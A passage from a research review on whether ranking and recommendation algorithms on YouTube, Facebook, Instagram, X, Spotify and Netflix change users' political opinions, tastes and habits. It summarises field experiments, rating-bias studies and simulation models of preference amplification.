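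Participants' years of earlier YouTube use are a harder problem. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it can't undo the effects of what they watched before the study. If YouTube had already shifted some participants' views as far as they would go, more slanted videos would have little effect on them. An experiment could partly avoid this by recruiting people who have barely used a platform or by choosing a new issue. Liu and colleagues used two familiar issues. For ethical reasons, they avoided topics such as white nationalism, where the rabbit-hole claim is most alarming.

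The 2019 changes weaken the evidence about which videos YouTube recommends more than the evidence about whether recommendations change people's views. Liu and colleagues made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so their results don't depend on YouTube having become more moderate. But the audits of 2020 to 2023 would be out of date if a future recommender led people to much more extreme videos.

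Language models may cause such a change. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three models reorder the 30 videos in YouTube's sidebar by how well they matched the last ten videos a person had watched. They focused on people with right-leaning histories. In YouTube's own order, a right-leaning video had about a 50% chance of ranking above another video. The models raised this to between 59% and 71%.

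With two of the models, conspiratorial or extremist videos also rose from 20% to 35% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. With the third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, their share did not clearly increase. When the researchers changed the instructions to ask for diverse viewpoints and less extreme material, the share fell to between 10% and 15% with all three models. The new rankings still matched people's interests about as well as YouTube's, or better. A simpler method that ranked videos by text similarity also favored like-minded and extreme videos, so the problem comes from matching a person's history closely rather than from language models as such.

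The models in this study had no incentive to influence viewers, because they followed a written instruction and did not learn from viewers' responses. Ghasemian and colleagues measured only what people would have seen, and human reviewers agreed with their classifier on only 62% of the videos it marked as conspiratorial or extreme. Even so, the study shows that the moderate recommendations found in 2023 result from design choices that a platform could reverse with a few lines of text.

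### Political views and tastes in video

A person's taste in videos can change while their views on the minimum wage stay the same. A viewer who has always opposed an increase might come to enjoy angry commentary about it and lose patience with calmer programs. A survey of opinions on the minimum wage would not detect this change. YouTube could also gain more from it than from a change in political views, because a taste for commentary leads directly to more viewing.

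A change in political views is not necessarily a change in preferences. Almost 90% of participants in Liu and colleagues' fourth study said they had learned something new, including about automation and the effects on businesses. Someone who turns against a higher minimum wage after hearing that it eliminates jobs may care about low-paid workers as much as before.

The experiments don't show whether tastes changed, because the two groups chose from different recommendations throughout. Conservatives on the slanted site watched more conservative videos, but the increase was about what random choice would produce. Liu and colleagues could have tested for a change in taste by offering both groups the same balanced set of videos at the end of the session and again a few months later. If people from the slanted site still chose more partisan videos and said they enjoyed them more, the recommendations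 would have changed what they like to watch, even if their answers about policy stayed the same.

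## Feed ranking on Facebook, Instagram and X

The YouTube experiments used a copy of the site or added news videos to people's watch histories. On Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers have reordered the posts in people's existing feeds for up to six months. A feed is the stream of posts someone sees on opening the app. A chronological feed starts with the newest posts from accounts the person follows. A ranked feed starts with the posts that the platform's software scores highest, usually on predicted engagement, and may include posts from accounts the person doesn't follow.

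### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

The largest tests came from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics who studied the 2020 US presidential election. Meta made the changes on its own systems. According to Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text and took no pay, and Meta could not block any results. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had limited the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

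Andrew Guess of Princeton University and his coauthors randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and left the rest on the usual ranked feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the two platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so a larger share came from sources with no clear leaning. Their exposure to uncivil content there fell by almost half, but they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, meaning those that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods.

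Guess and his coauthors had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization. Iyer reports that it had no detectable effect on affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge of the election or turnout.

Nyhan and colleagues ran a second experiment over the same three months with 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, Meta ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 55th percentile. Users also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw, which partly offset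 the change.

The partnership has kept publishing results from 2020, and the more recent ones are similar. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge when Meta removed political ads for six weeks before the election. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed posts from untrustworthy sources, and this did not change attitudes either. However, Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day.

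For the median Facebook user in 2020, posts about political or social issues made up 6.9% of what appeared in the feed, so a new ranking mostly rearranged posts about other things. This may explain some of the null results. In the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, project leaders Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker said that changing the algorithm for a few months probably wouldn't change political attitudes, but that they didn't know why.

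### Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed its ranking while the experiments were running. Around the election it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims and incitement. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, some of them demoted a post in proportion to the probability, estimated by Meta's software, that it contained hate speech or incitement. So the control group in the chronological-feed experiment did not have Facebook's ordinary ranking throughout.

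*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of the emergency measures from a separate set of Facebook data. From election day on, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and his coauthors had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that gap.

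If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1. Undoing the measures' 24% cut gives 59.1 / 0.76 = 77.8, so by this rough calculation, ordinary ranking would have reduced the share of untrustworthy content by about 22%, not 41%. This probably overcorrects, since the measures covered only the last seven of the thirteen weeks. The two teams also measured untrustworthiness differently.

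Guess and his coauthors acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This answers only part of the criticism, because Bagchi and colleagues object that the paper did not report the change to the system during the study.

The criticism weakens the claim that ranking protects people from misinformation more than it weakens the finding on attitudes, but it leaves some doubt about that finding too. If ordinary ranking polarizes people and the emergency version doesn't, neither group had a polarizing feed in the weeks before the final survey, and the experiment would have understated the effect of ordinary ranking.

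### Turning ranking on and off on X

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years, so the researchers could learn only what happens when ranking stops. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also covers what happens when ranking starts. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they used. Without needing X's cooperation, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September.

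Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 76% had started on the ranked feed, the default. Random assignment therefore produced four groups. The opinions in this table come from the final survey, and the last row covers only the 2,387 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

| | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Ranked to chronological |
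|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The first two groups differ in every row, but the last two are nearly the same. People who switched to the ranked feed also ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along.

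Gauthier and colleagues then combined related questions into broader measures. The next table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, adjusted for people's characteristics before the study. For the four opinion measures, positive numbers mean more conservative answers, which on Ukraine means more pro-Kremlin ones.

| Measure | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
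| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| All policy and news opinions | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Trump investigations | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of turning ranking on, for all opinions combined, is 0.04 to 0.21. None of the effects of turning it off was statistically significant. If turning ranking off undid the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14, nearly three times the standard error implied by the published figures, so chance would not easily explain the difference.

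The experiment changed opinions on particular questions but not partisanship or feelings about the parties, which Gauthier and colleagues suggest are too rigid to change in seven weeks. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

These changes may not be preference shifts. People could think less of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, because of new claims about him, true or false, and the survey had no question about why opinions had changed.

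### The accounts people kept following

To explain why turning ranking off didn't reverse the change, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes. They came less often from news organizations (11% of posts, compared with 27% in the chronological feed) and more often from political activists (27%, compared with 22%). The ranked feed also had more conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and more liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

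In their account, the ranked feed shows people posts from conservative activists they don't follow, and some people like the posts and follow the activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these people continue to see the activists' posts after ranking is turned off.

People who switched to the ranked feed increased the number of conservative activists they followed, but not the number of liberal accounts. In their chronological feeds, 60% more of the posts would come from conservative accounts than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

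This evidence is thinner than the evidence on opinions. The researchers could collect account lists for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. Among them, the share following any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people. That is too few to explain an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations, so most of the effect must have come from people who already followed conservative accounts and added more, or from the ranked feed itself.

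Gauthier and colleagues also never turned ranking on for someone and then off again. To infer that the effect lasts, they rely on what people would have seen on a chronological feed and on the lack of change among long-standing users of the ranked feed. They could have tested this directly by switching the 580 people back for another seven weeks and repeating the survey.

Another experiment on X independently supports the mechanism. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers offered users an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. This improved feelings toward the opposing party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. The experiment measured feelings about the parties, which the feed switch did not change, but it shows that the accounts a person follows can have a lasting influence.

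### Whether this reconciles X with Facebook

If the same thing happened on Facebook, people had chosen their pages and groups during years of ranked feeds, and three months of chronological order would not undo those choices. This could explain why Guess and his coauthors found no change in attitudes. It also fits experiments in which people left the platform and so stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. One such experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, found that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization.

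Nyhan and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that followed accounts sustain people's opinions. It showed people about a third less content from the like-minded friends, pages and groups they had already chosen, and their attitudes still didn't change. If followed accounts did sustain opinions, the reduction should have had some effect. The remaining two-thirds may have been enough to sustain them, or opinions may persist once formed, whatever the feed contains. In the second case, the asymmetry would be real, but followed accounts would not be its main cause.

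The two sets of results may also conflict less than they appear to. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations, the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. The Meta experiments mostly measured polarization, knowledge and participation, while the effect on X appeared in policy priorities and views of current events. Switching feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarization on any of the three platforms.

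Another difficulty is that the people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older than the other participants, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and got similar results. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently when they lose it.

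The chronological users may also have used the ranked feed before. It was the default, so they had to opt out of it, and some may have spent months on it first. If a first exposure has lasting effects, those who had used it should already have shown part of the effect when the experiment began. Either the effect wears off, or the 2023 algorithm favored different content from the one they had left. The results fit a lasting effect of first exposure only if many of the chronological users had seen little of the ranked feed as it was in 2023.

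The experiment measured the direction of the shift only on X, over seven weeks in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn. Even the effect on engagement may depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from X's ranked feed to a chronological one, and engagement rose in about a third of the months it examined. The simulation uses records of who shared whose posts, so it can't confirm or refute the experiment, but it is a reason not to treat those seven weeks as typical.

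### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes many things at once, including which topics appear and how much news people see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the ranking of hostile political posts. During the 2024 presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each person's ranked feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in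 detail.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension left the feed unchanged for the first three. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, who then saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

Afterwards, participants rated their warmth toward people in the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with the control group, ratings were 2.11 points higher among people who saw fewer hostile posts (range 0.15 to 4.06) and 2.48 points lower among people who saw more (range 0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in US affective polarization. Both ranges come close to zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in both experiments the group that saw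 more hostile posts reported less warmth. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, although this didn't last until the final survey. The paper reports no later follow-up on warmth, so it is unclear how long that change lasted.

This looks more like a preference shift than most of the effects in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, because warmth toward a group is a kind of liking. The warmth might still come from new beliefs about the group, though.

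*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings for much longer. The study had 9,386 participants and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, except in the control group. Of the five new rankings, one promoted constructive posts, a second did the same and also demoted toxic ones, and a third inserted posts from credible news outlets. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the parties, and a fifth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

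Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Adding news and demoting toxic posts had the clearest effects, each a little over 0.04 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not detectably change.

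The effects are small, and Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten outcomes. If none of the rankings had any effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one outcome would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. There is more reason to believe the polarization result, because the estimates for all five rankings point the same way and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people mostly use social media on phones, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might see a larger effect.

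### Engagement and what people say they want

Ranking posts to maximize engagement would be less concerning if people engaged only with posts they wanted to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts from the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post, including whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

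Compared with the chronological posts, the ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents. They wanted the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so for political posts, higher engagement did not mean people got more of what they said they wanted.

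Ranking posts by people's ratings would fix only part of this. Milli and colleagues built each person a third feed from the ten posts they had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. Each person rated only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that they would have welcomed.

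By contrast, the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced polarization, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mostly from two of the five rankings, the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization about as much as the one that added news, with no clear decline in people's experiences. A platform that wants less hostility and more satisfied users would have to measure both, because improving one doesn't guarantee improving the other.

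### Whether changing opinions paid

The experiments on X show that ranking can change political opinions and feelings. Simulated recommenders made it plausible that ranking software changes people because doing so raises its score, but the experiments don't show that this happened on X.

X's score in 2023 was certainly human-dependent. According to Milli and colleagues, code the company published that spring ranked posts by predictions of ten types of engagement, such as reposting, replying or lingering on a post for two minutes. Each prediction was about how a person would respond to a single post, so the ranking was close to myopic. In the simulations, myopic recommenders also shifted their users' preferences.

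Turning on feed ranking raised engagement and changed opinions, but the rise in engagement doesn't depend on the change in opinions. Posts that attract five times as many likes would probably engage people whether or not their politics changed. New follows may also have given X a lasting supply of posts that these users respond to, which could benefit X even if no one's opinions changed. Gauthier and colleagues don't report whether engagement rose most among the people whose opinions changed.

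The tests of other rankings also give little support to the idea that hostile users are worth more to X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they removed hostile posts. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people became slightly less polarized and used X for 0.32 minutes more a day. Use of Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day. These figures combine the appeal of the new posts with any effect of changing the reader, so they can't show how much a changed reader is worth. They do show that X could have reduced polarization without reducing the time people spent on the site.

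The conservative direction of the shift also has simpler explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political posts, which in this case happened to be more conservative, and that changes in attitude may be a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects could also depend on what a platform's owner prefers. If Musk had wanted more conservative posts in the feed, that aim would have been his rather than one the software learned from users' responses. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content before he bought the company. This fits Quattrociocchi's explanation better, although both could be true.

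X could test whether it gains from changes in users' opinions by extending Gauthier and colleagues' design. After the seven weeks, it would show the same new posts to people who had switched to the ranked feed and people who had stayed on the chronological one. If those who had switched engaged more, their earlier exposure to the ranked feed would have made them more valuable to X. A survey could then check whether the difference was largest among people whose opinions had changed.

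Evidence that the system acted on such a gain would have to come from how X develops its rankings. A myopic ranking would not by itself be optimized for this gain, but Milli and colleagues point out that platforms also test competing rankings and look for the ones that keep users coming back. A similar selection among learners in Krueger and colleagues' simulations favored myopic learners that changed their users. If X's tests ran long enough for changes in users to affect how often they returned, its engineers could have selected a ranking because it changed people, without knowing it.

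## Recommendations and tastes in shopping, music and short video

Recommenders may also change what people like to buy, listen to or watch. People are less attached to their tastes in entertainment than to their political views, so these tastes may be easier to change.

When a recommender changes and people's consumption changes with it, they may have acquired a taste or a habit, or they may only be seeing different items. If the evidence is a rating, they may have changed only what they report. People's behavior after the recommendations stop can help distinguish these explanations.

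| What changed | What should happen after recommendations stop |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Choices return to normal almost at once |
| Habit | Choices return slowly, and people may not say they enjoy the item more |
| Report | Ratings return to normal once people no longer see the system's prediction |
| Taste | Choices and stated enjoyment both stay changed, even in another app |

If people keep choosing what was recommended to them, that alone doesn't prove their tastes have changed. Someone who finds a good podcast through a recommendation may keep listening because they now know it exists. A quick return to old choices is easier to interpret, since a lasting taste or a strong habit wouldn't disappear within days.

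### Ratings that follow predictions

Some shops and streaming services predict how many stars a customer will give an item and display the prediction. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review their experiments on whether such predictions influence the ratings people give after trying the item. The first experiments appeared in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

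In one study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Everyone except a control group also saw a predicted rating that supposedly came from a recommender, but the researchers had set it at either 1.5 or 4.5. The control group's average rating was 3.22.

| When people saw the prediction | Average rating, prediction of 1.5 | Average rating, prediction of 4.5 |
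|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system described as unfinished | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterward can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching the episode, so it probably influenced their answer. The effect was too small to detect when the researchers described the system as in an early stage of development. This suggests that people treat a prediction they trust as evidence of how good the show was.

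Later experiments raised or lowered a working recommender's predictions by up to 1.5 stars. When 61 people rated jokes, their ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for each star of alteration, and Adomavicius and colleagues give this figure for the effect in general. It may be too high for television. In their second television experiment, the raised and lowered predictions differed by three stars, but the ratings of the people who saw them differed by only 0.52 stars, or about 0.17 stars for each star of difference in the predictions.

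Predicted ratings also affect what people will pay. In the three experiments in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, participants named their own prices for digital songs, from 0 to 99 cents. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, showing a prediction one star higher raised these prices by almost 20%. *Shawn Curley*, a Carlson School of Management profile of one of the researchers, puts the increase at 10% to 15%. The effect remained when participants had to sample each song before naming a price.

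Participants were buying the songs, so careless answers probably don't explain the result. But paying more for a song doesn't show that they liked it more. Someone who has heard a song once may take a high prediction as a sign that it will still sound good on the tenth hearing, which would be a change in belief.

All these results are changes in what people report or offer to pay shortly after seeing a number. Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts even a day. A stronger test would let participants choose freely among the songs and rate them again a month later, with no predictions shown, to see whether they still favored the songs with inflated predictions.

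The effect also seems to depend on people seeing a predicted rating. People who were shown lists of recommended items without predicted ratings had no detectable bias in their later judgments. Short-video feeds don't show viewers a predicted rating for the next clip, so these experiments give little reason to think that people like a video more because a feed chose it.

### How altered ratings feed into later recommendations

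Ratings that shift toward a system's predictions become data for its next round of predictions. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and the system predicts 4. If seeing the prediction moves her rating 35% of the way toward it, she reports 3.35. The system's error then appears to be 0.65 stars, although the prediction was 1 star above the rating she would have given on her own.

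If the system predicts 3.35 for a similar film, she will report about 3.12, and about 3.04 for the next. The error shrinks every time, so under these assumptions the influence on ratings only delays the correction.

Deliberate inflation has a more lasting effect. Suppose a shop always displays one star more than its model predicts, and the model keeps learning from the ratings that customers report. Let x be the number of stars by which the model ends up above the customer's unaided opinion. The displayed number is then x + 1 stars too high, and the model settles where

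x = 0.35 (x + 1)

This gives x ≈ 0.54. The model permanently overestimates her liking by about half a star, and her own ratings appear to confirm the estimate.

This creates an influence incentive. If engineers score a recommender by how closely its predictions match people's ratings, displaying the predictions raises the score, because people shift their ratings toward the predictions they see. The score can rise this way even if no one's tastes change. However, the experimenters chose what to display in these studies, so the results are not evidence that any recommender has learned to exploit the effect.

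Changing the design of the display reduces the bias only a little. Adomavicius and colleagues tested seven designs and found that graphics caused less bias than numbers, but no design removed it. A separate problem is that people mostly rate what the system has shown them, so a model trained on their ratings learns little about the items it hasn't shown.

### A model of preference amplification

A feed can influence people without displaying any predictions if they grow fonder of whatever it shows them. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris and colleagues assume that this happens and work out the consequences. Their recommender describes each user and each item by a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score s. The predicted probability that the user will like the item is σ(s), which equals one half when s is zero and approaches 1 as s grows.

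The user's true probability of liking the item differs from this prediction:

true probability = σ(s) + γ α r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 s exp(−s²)

The drift r(s) has the same sign as the item's score. It is weak when the user is nearly indifferent or already has a firm opinion. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user is influenced, and α keeps the result between 0 and 1.

For a user with γ = 0.5 and a video with a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that she will like the video, but the true chance is 79%. Because she likes such videos more often than predicted, the recommender raises its estimate of her interest and shows her more of them, and she again likes them more often than predicted. The reverse happens with videos she is inclined to dislike.

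Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the recommender's estimate of a user's tastes becomes more extreme on average at every step, if the user isn't completely indifferent at the start and the items vary in every dimension the system uses. If the items' features are also uncorrelated and on a common scale, every nonzero score moves further from zero. In simulations, tastes changed fastest in users who were easily influenced. The range of recommendations narrowed most when the system strongly favored the items with the highest scores.

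Much of this follows from the drift formula, in which the user's interest always stays ahead of the system's estimate. The simulated users don't get bored, and nothing outside the platform influences them. If γ were zero, the amplification would disappear.

Some of the simulations took users' initial tastes from real film and song ratings by the 50 most active raters in each of two datasets. The formula produced all the later changes, so the results don't show that any film viewer's or music listener's taste narrowed.

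The simulations are more informative about how a recommender finds rare content. Even when objectionable items made up only 0.1% of the collection, the system learned to show them to receptive users. It chose what else to try based on each user's response to ordinary items that resembled the objectionable ones. Removing most of the objectionable items therefore did not keep the rest away from the people most interested in them.

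Facebook also ran an experiment with real users. It selected people for whom more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week were probably borderline nudity, which its rules allowed. For about 37,000 of them, it multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Over three weeks, they saw fewer and fewer of these videos compared with a control group of the same size, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

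If these people's tastes had fully adapted to their feeds, removing the videos should have reduced engagement. Engagement rose instead, which suggests that Facebook had been showing them more borderline videos than they wanted. But people may want to watch such videos and still be reluctant to like or comment on them in public, so interactions don't reliably show taste. The experiment shows that exposure changed and that Facebook benefited from reversing the narrowing. To find out whether tastes had changed, Facebook could have offered both groups the same mix of videos after the three weeks and compared what they chose.

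### Spotify after personalization stopped

Spotify's podcast experiment comes closer to that test. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, everyone's home screen included a row of ten podcasts to try. For about half of them, a neural network chose the podcasts from their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country.

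Personalization increased the number of people who played a podcast by 36% and the number of podcasts played per person by 29%. All of this increase came from people who would not otherwise have played any. Those who would have played one anyway played slightly fewer, and their listening became about 11% less varied, on a measure that is zero when a person listens to only one category. Listeners also became about 6% more different from one another.

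Personalization also increased plays by about 10% from parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, such as search and the user's library. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations might affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that some people noticed a podcast on the home screen and looked it up later.

Listening after the experiment supports the simpler explanation. Over the next eleven weeks, the differences in the amount and variety of listening shrank quickly, and some disappeared. This happened both with podcasts people found for themselves and with those they played from the home screen. If personalization had created many lasting podcast habits or new tastes, the group with more first-time listeners should have kept listening more than the other group.

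This is the best evidence among these experiments that a large change in consumption can occur without a lasting change in taste, but the intervention was small. The ten suggestions never changed, and the row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. Afterwards, Spotify also varied how often it showed podcasts on the home screen, which makes the later comparison less reliable. Because the control group saw recommendations too, the experiment measures the effect of personalizing them, not the effect of a year of recommendations compared with none.

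### Variety in shopping and television

Recommendations don't always narrow what individuals consume. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyzed an experiment that tested "customers who bought this item also bought"-style suggestions with 1.1 million users of a North American retailer's website. According to Holtz and colleagues, individual shoppers' purchases became no less varied and perhaps more varied, while the variety of purchases across all shoppers fell.

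Those two results are compatible. If four shoppers each buy a different product and recommendations then lead all four to buy the same two, each shopper has more variety but the group has less. On Spotify, individual listeners had less variety and the group had more. Whether recommendations narrow consumption therefore depends on the algorithm, the setting and the measure, and neither pattern shows whether people's tastes have changed.

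A much larger experiment at Netflix, covering nearly 8.6 million people, also changed exposure. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared subscribers whose recommender stayed frozen for 60 days in early 2025 with subscribers who received every improvement Netflix made in that time. The improvements increased viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%, and they moved viewing from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones.

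Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which how much each person likes a title is fixed and a recommendation only makes the title easier to find. The results fit that model but don't test it, because the two groups kept seeing different recommendations. Netflix could test it by giving both groups the same recommender at the end of such an experiment and checking whether they still chose different kinds of titles.

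Netflix's recommender has a human-dependent objective because it learns from plays and ratings, which are proxies for whether subscribers stay. It can increase engagement a great deal by matching subscribers' existing tastes, without changing them. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, which indicates the size of this gain. A strategy of changing tastes would have to compete with that gain.

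*Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, balanced the range of skin tones in the images it suggested. Across six countries, engagement with the previously underrepresented images rose by 15%, while overall activity didn't change. Users may have come to like a wider range of images, or they may have wanted it all along but seldom seen it.

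These explanations are also hard to separate using long records of behavior. The book site Goodreads had no algorithmic recommendations for its first four or five years, so researchers can compare activity before and after they were introduced. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) reports that the genres in Goodreads users' activity became less varied after 2012, but finds no clear evidence that recommendations caused this. Users, the catalog and the amount of data all changed over the same period, and recommendations are less prominent on Goodreads than on many other sites.

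### Habits in social media and short video

Researchers can test for habit by temporarily changing how much people use a service and seeing whether the change lasts once its cause is removed. For their 2022 paper *Digital Addiction*, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use social media less for a limited time. The people continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that present use partly depends on past use.

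Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also let people set limits on their own future screen time, which reduced use substantially. Someone with no self-control problem would have little reason to set a limit. Using an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That share depends on the model, but the experiment is a strong reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of what people want.

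Such a habit benefits any platform that profits from use, because an extra hour today makes another hour more likely next month. A recommender optimized for long-term use would therefore be rewarded for building habits. But the payments changed people's total use of social media, so the experiment can't show how much of the habit comes from recommendations or whether any recommender selects videos because they are habit-forming.

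Experiments on short video have mostly measured immediate responses. *WatchLens* (2026) compares lists of videos from the category a person is already watching with lists drawn evenly from five categories. Within a single visit, people shown the mixed lists went back to the home feed more often but left the platform at about the same rate.

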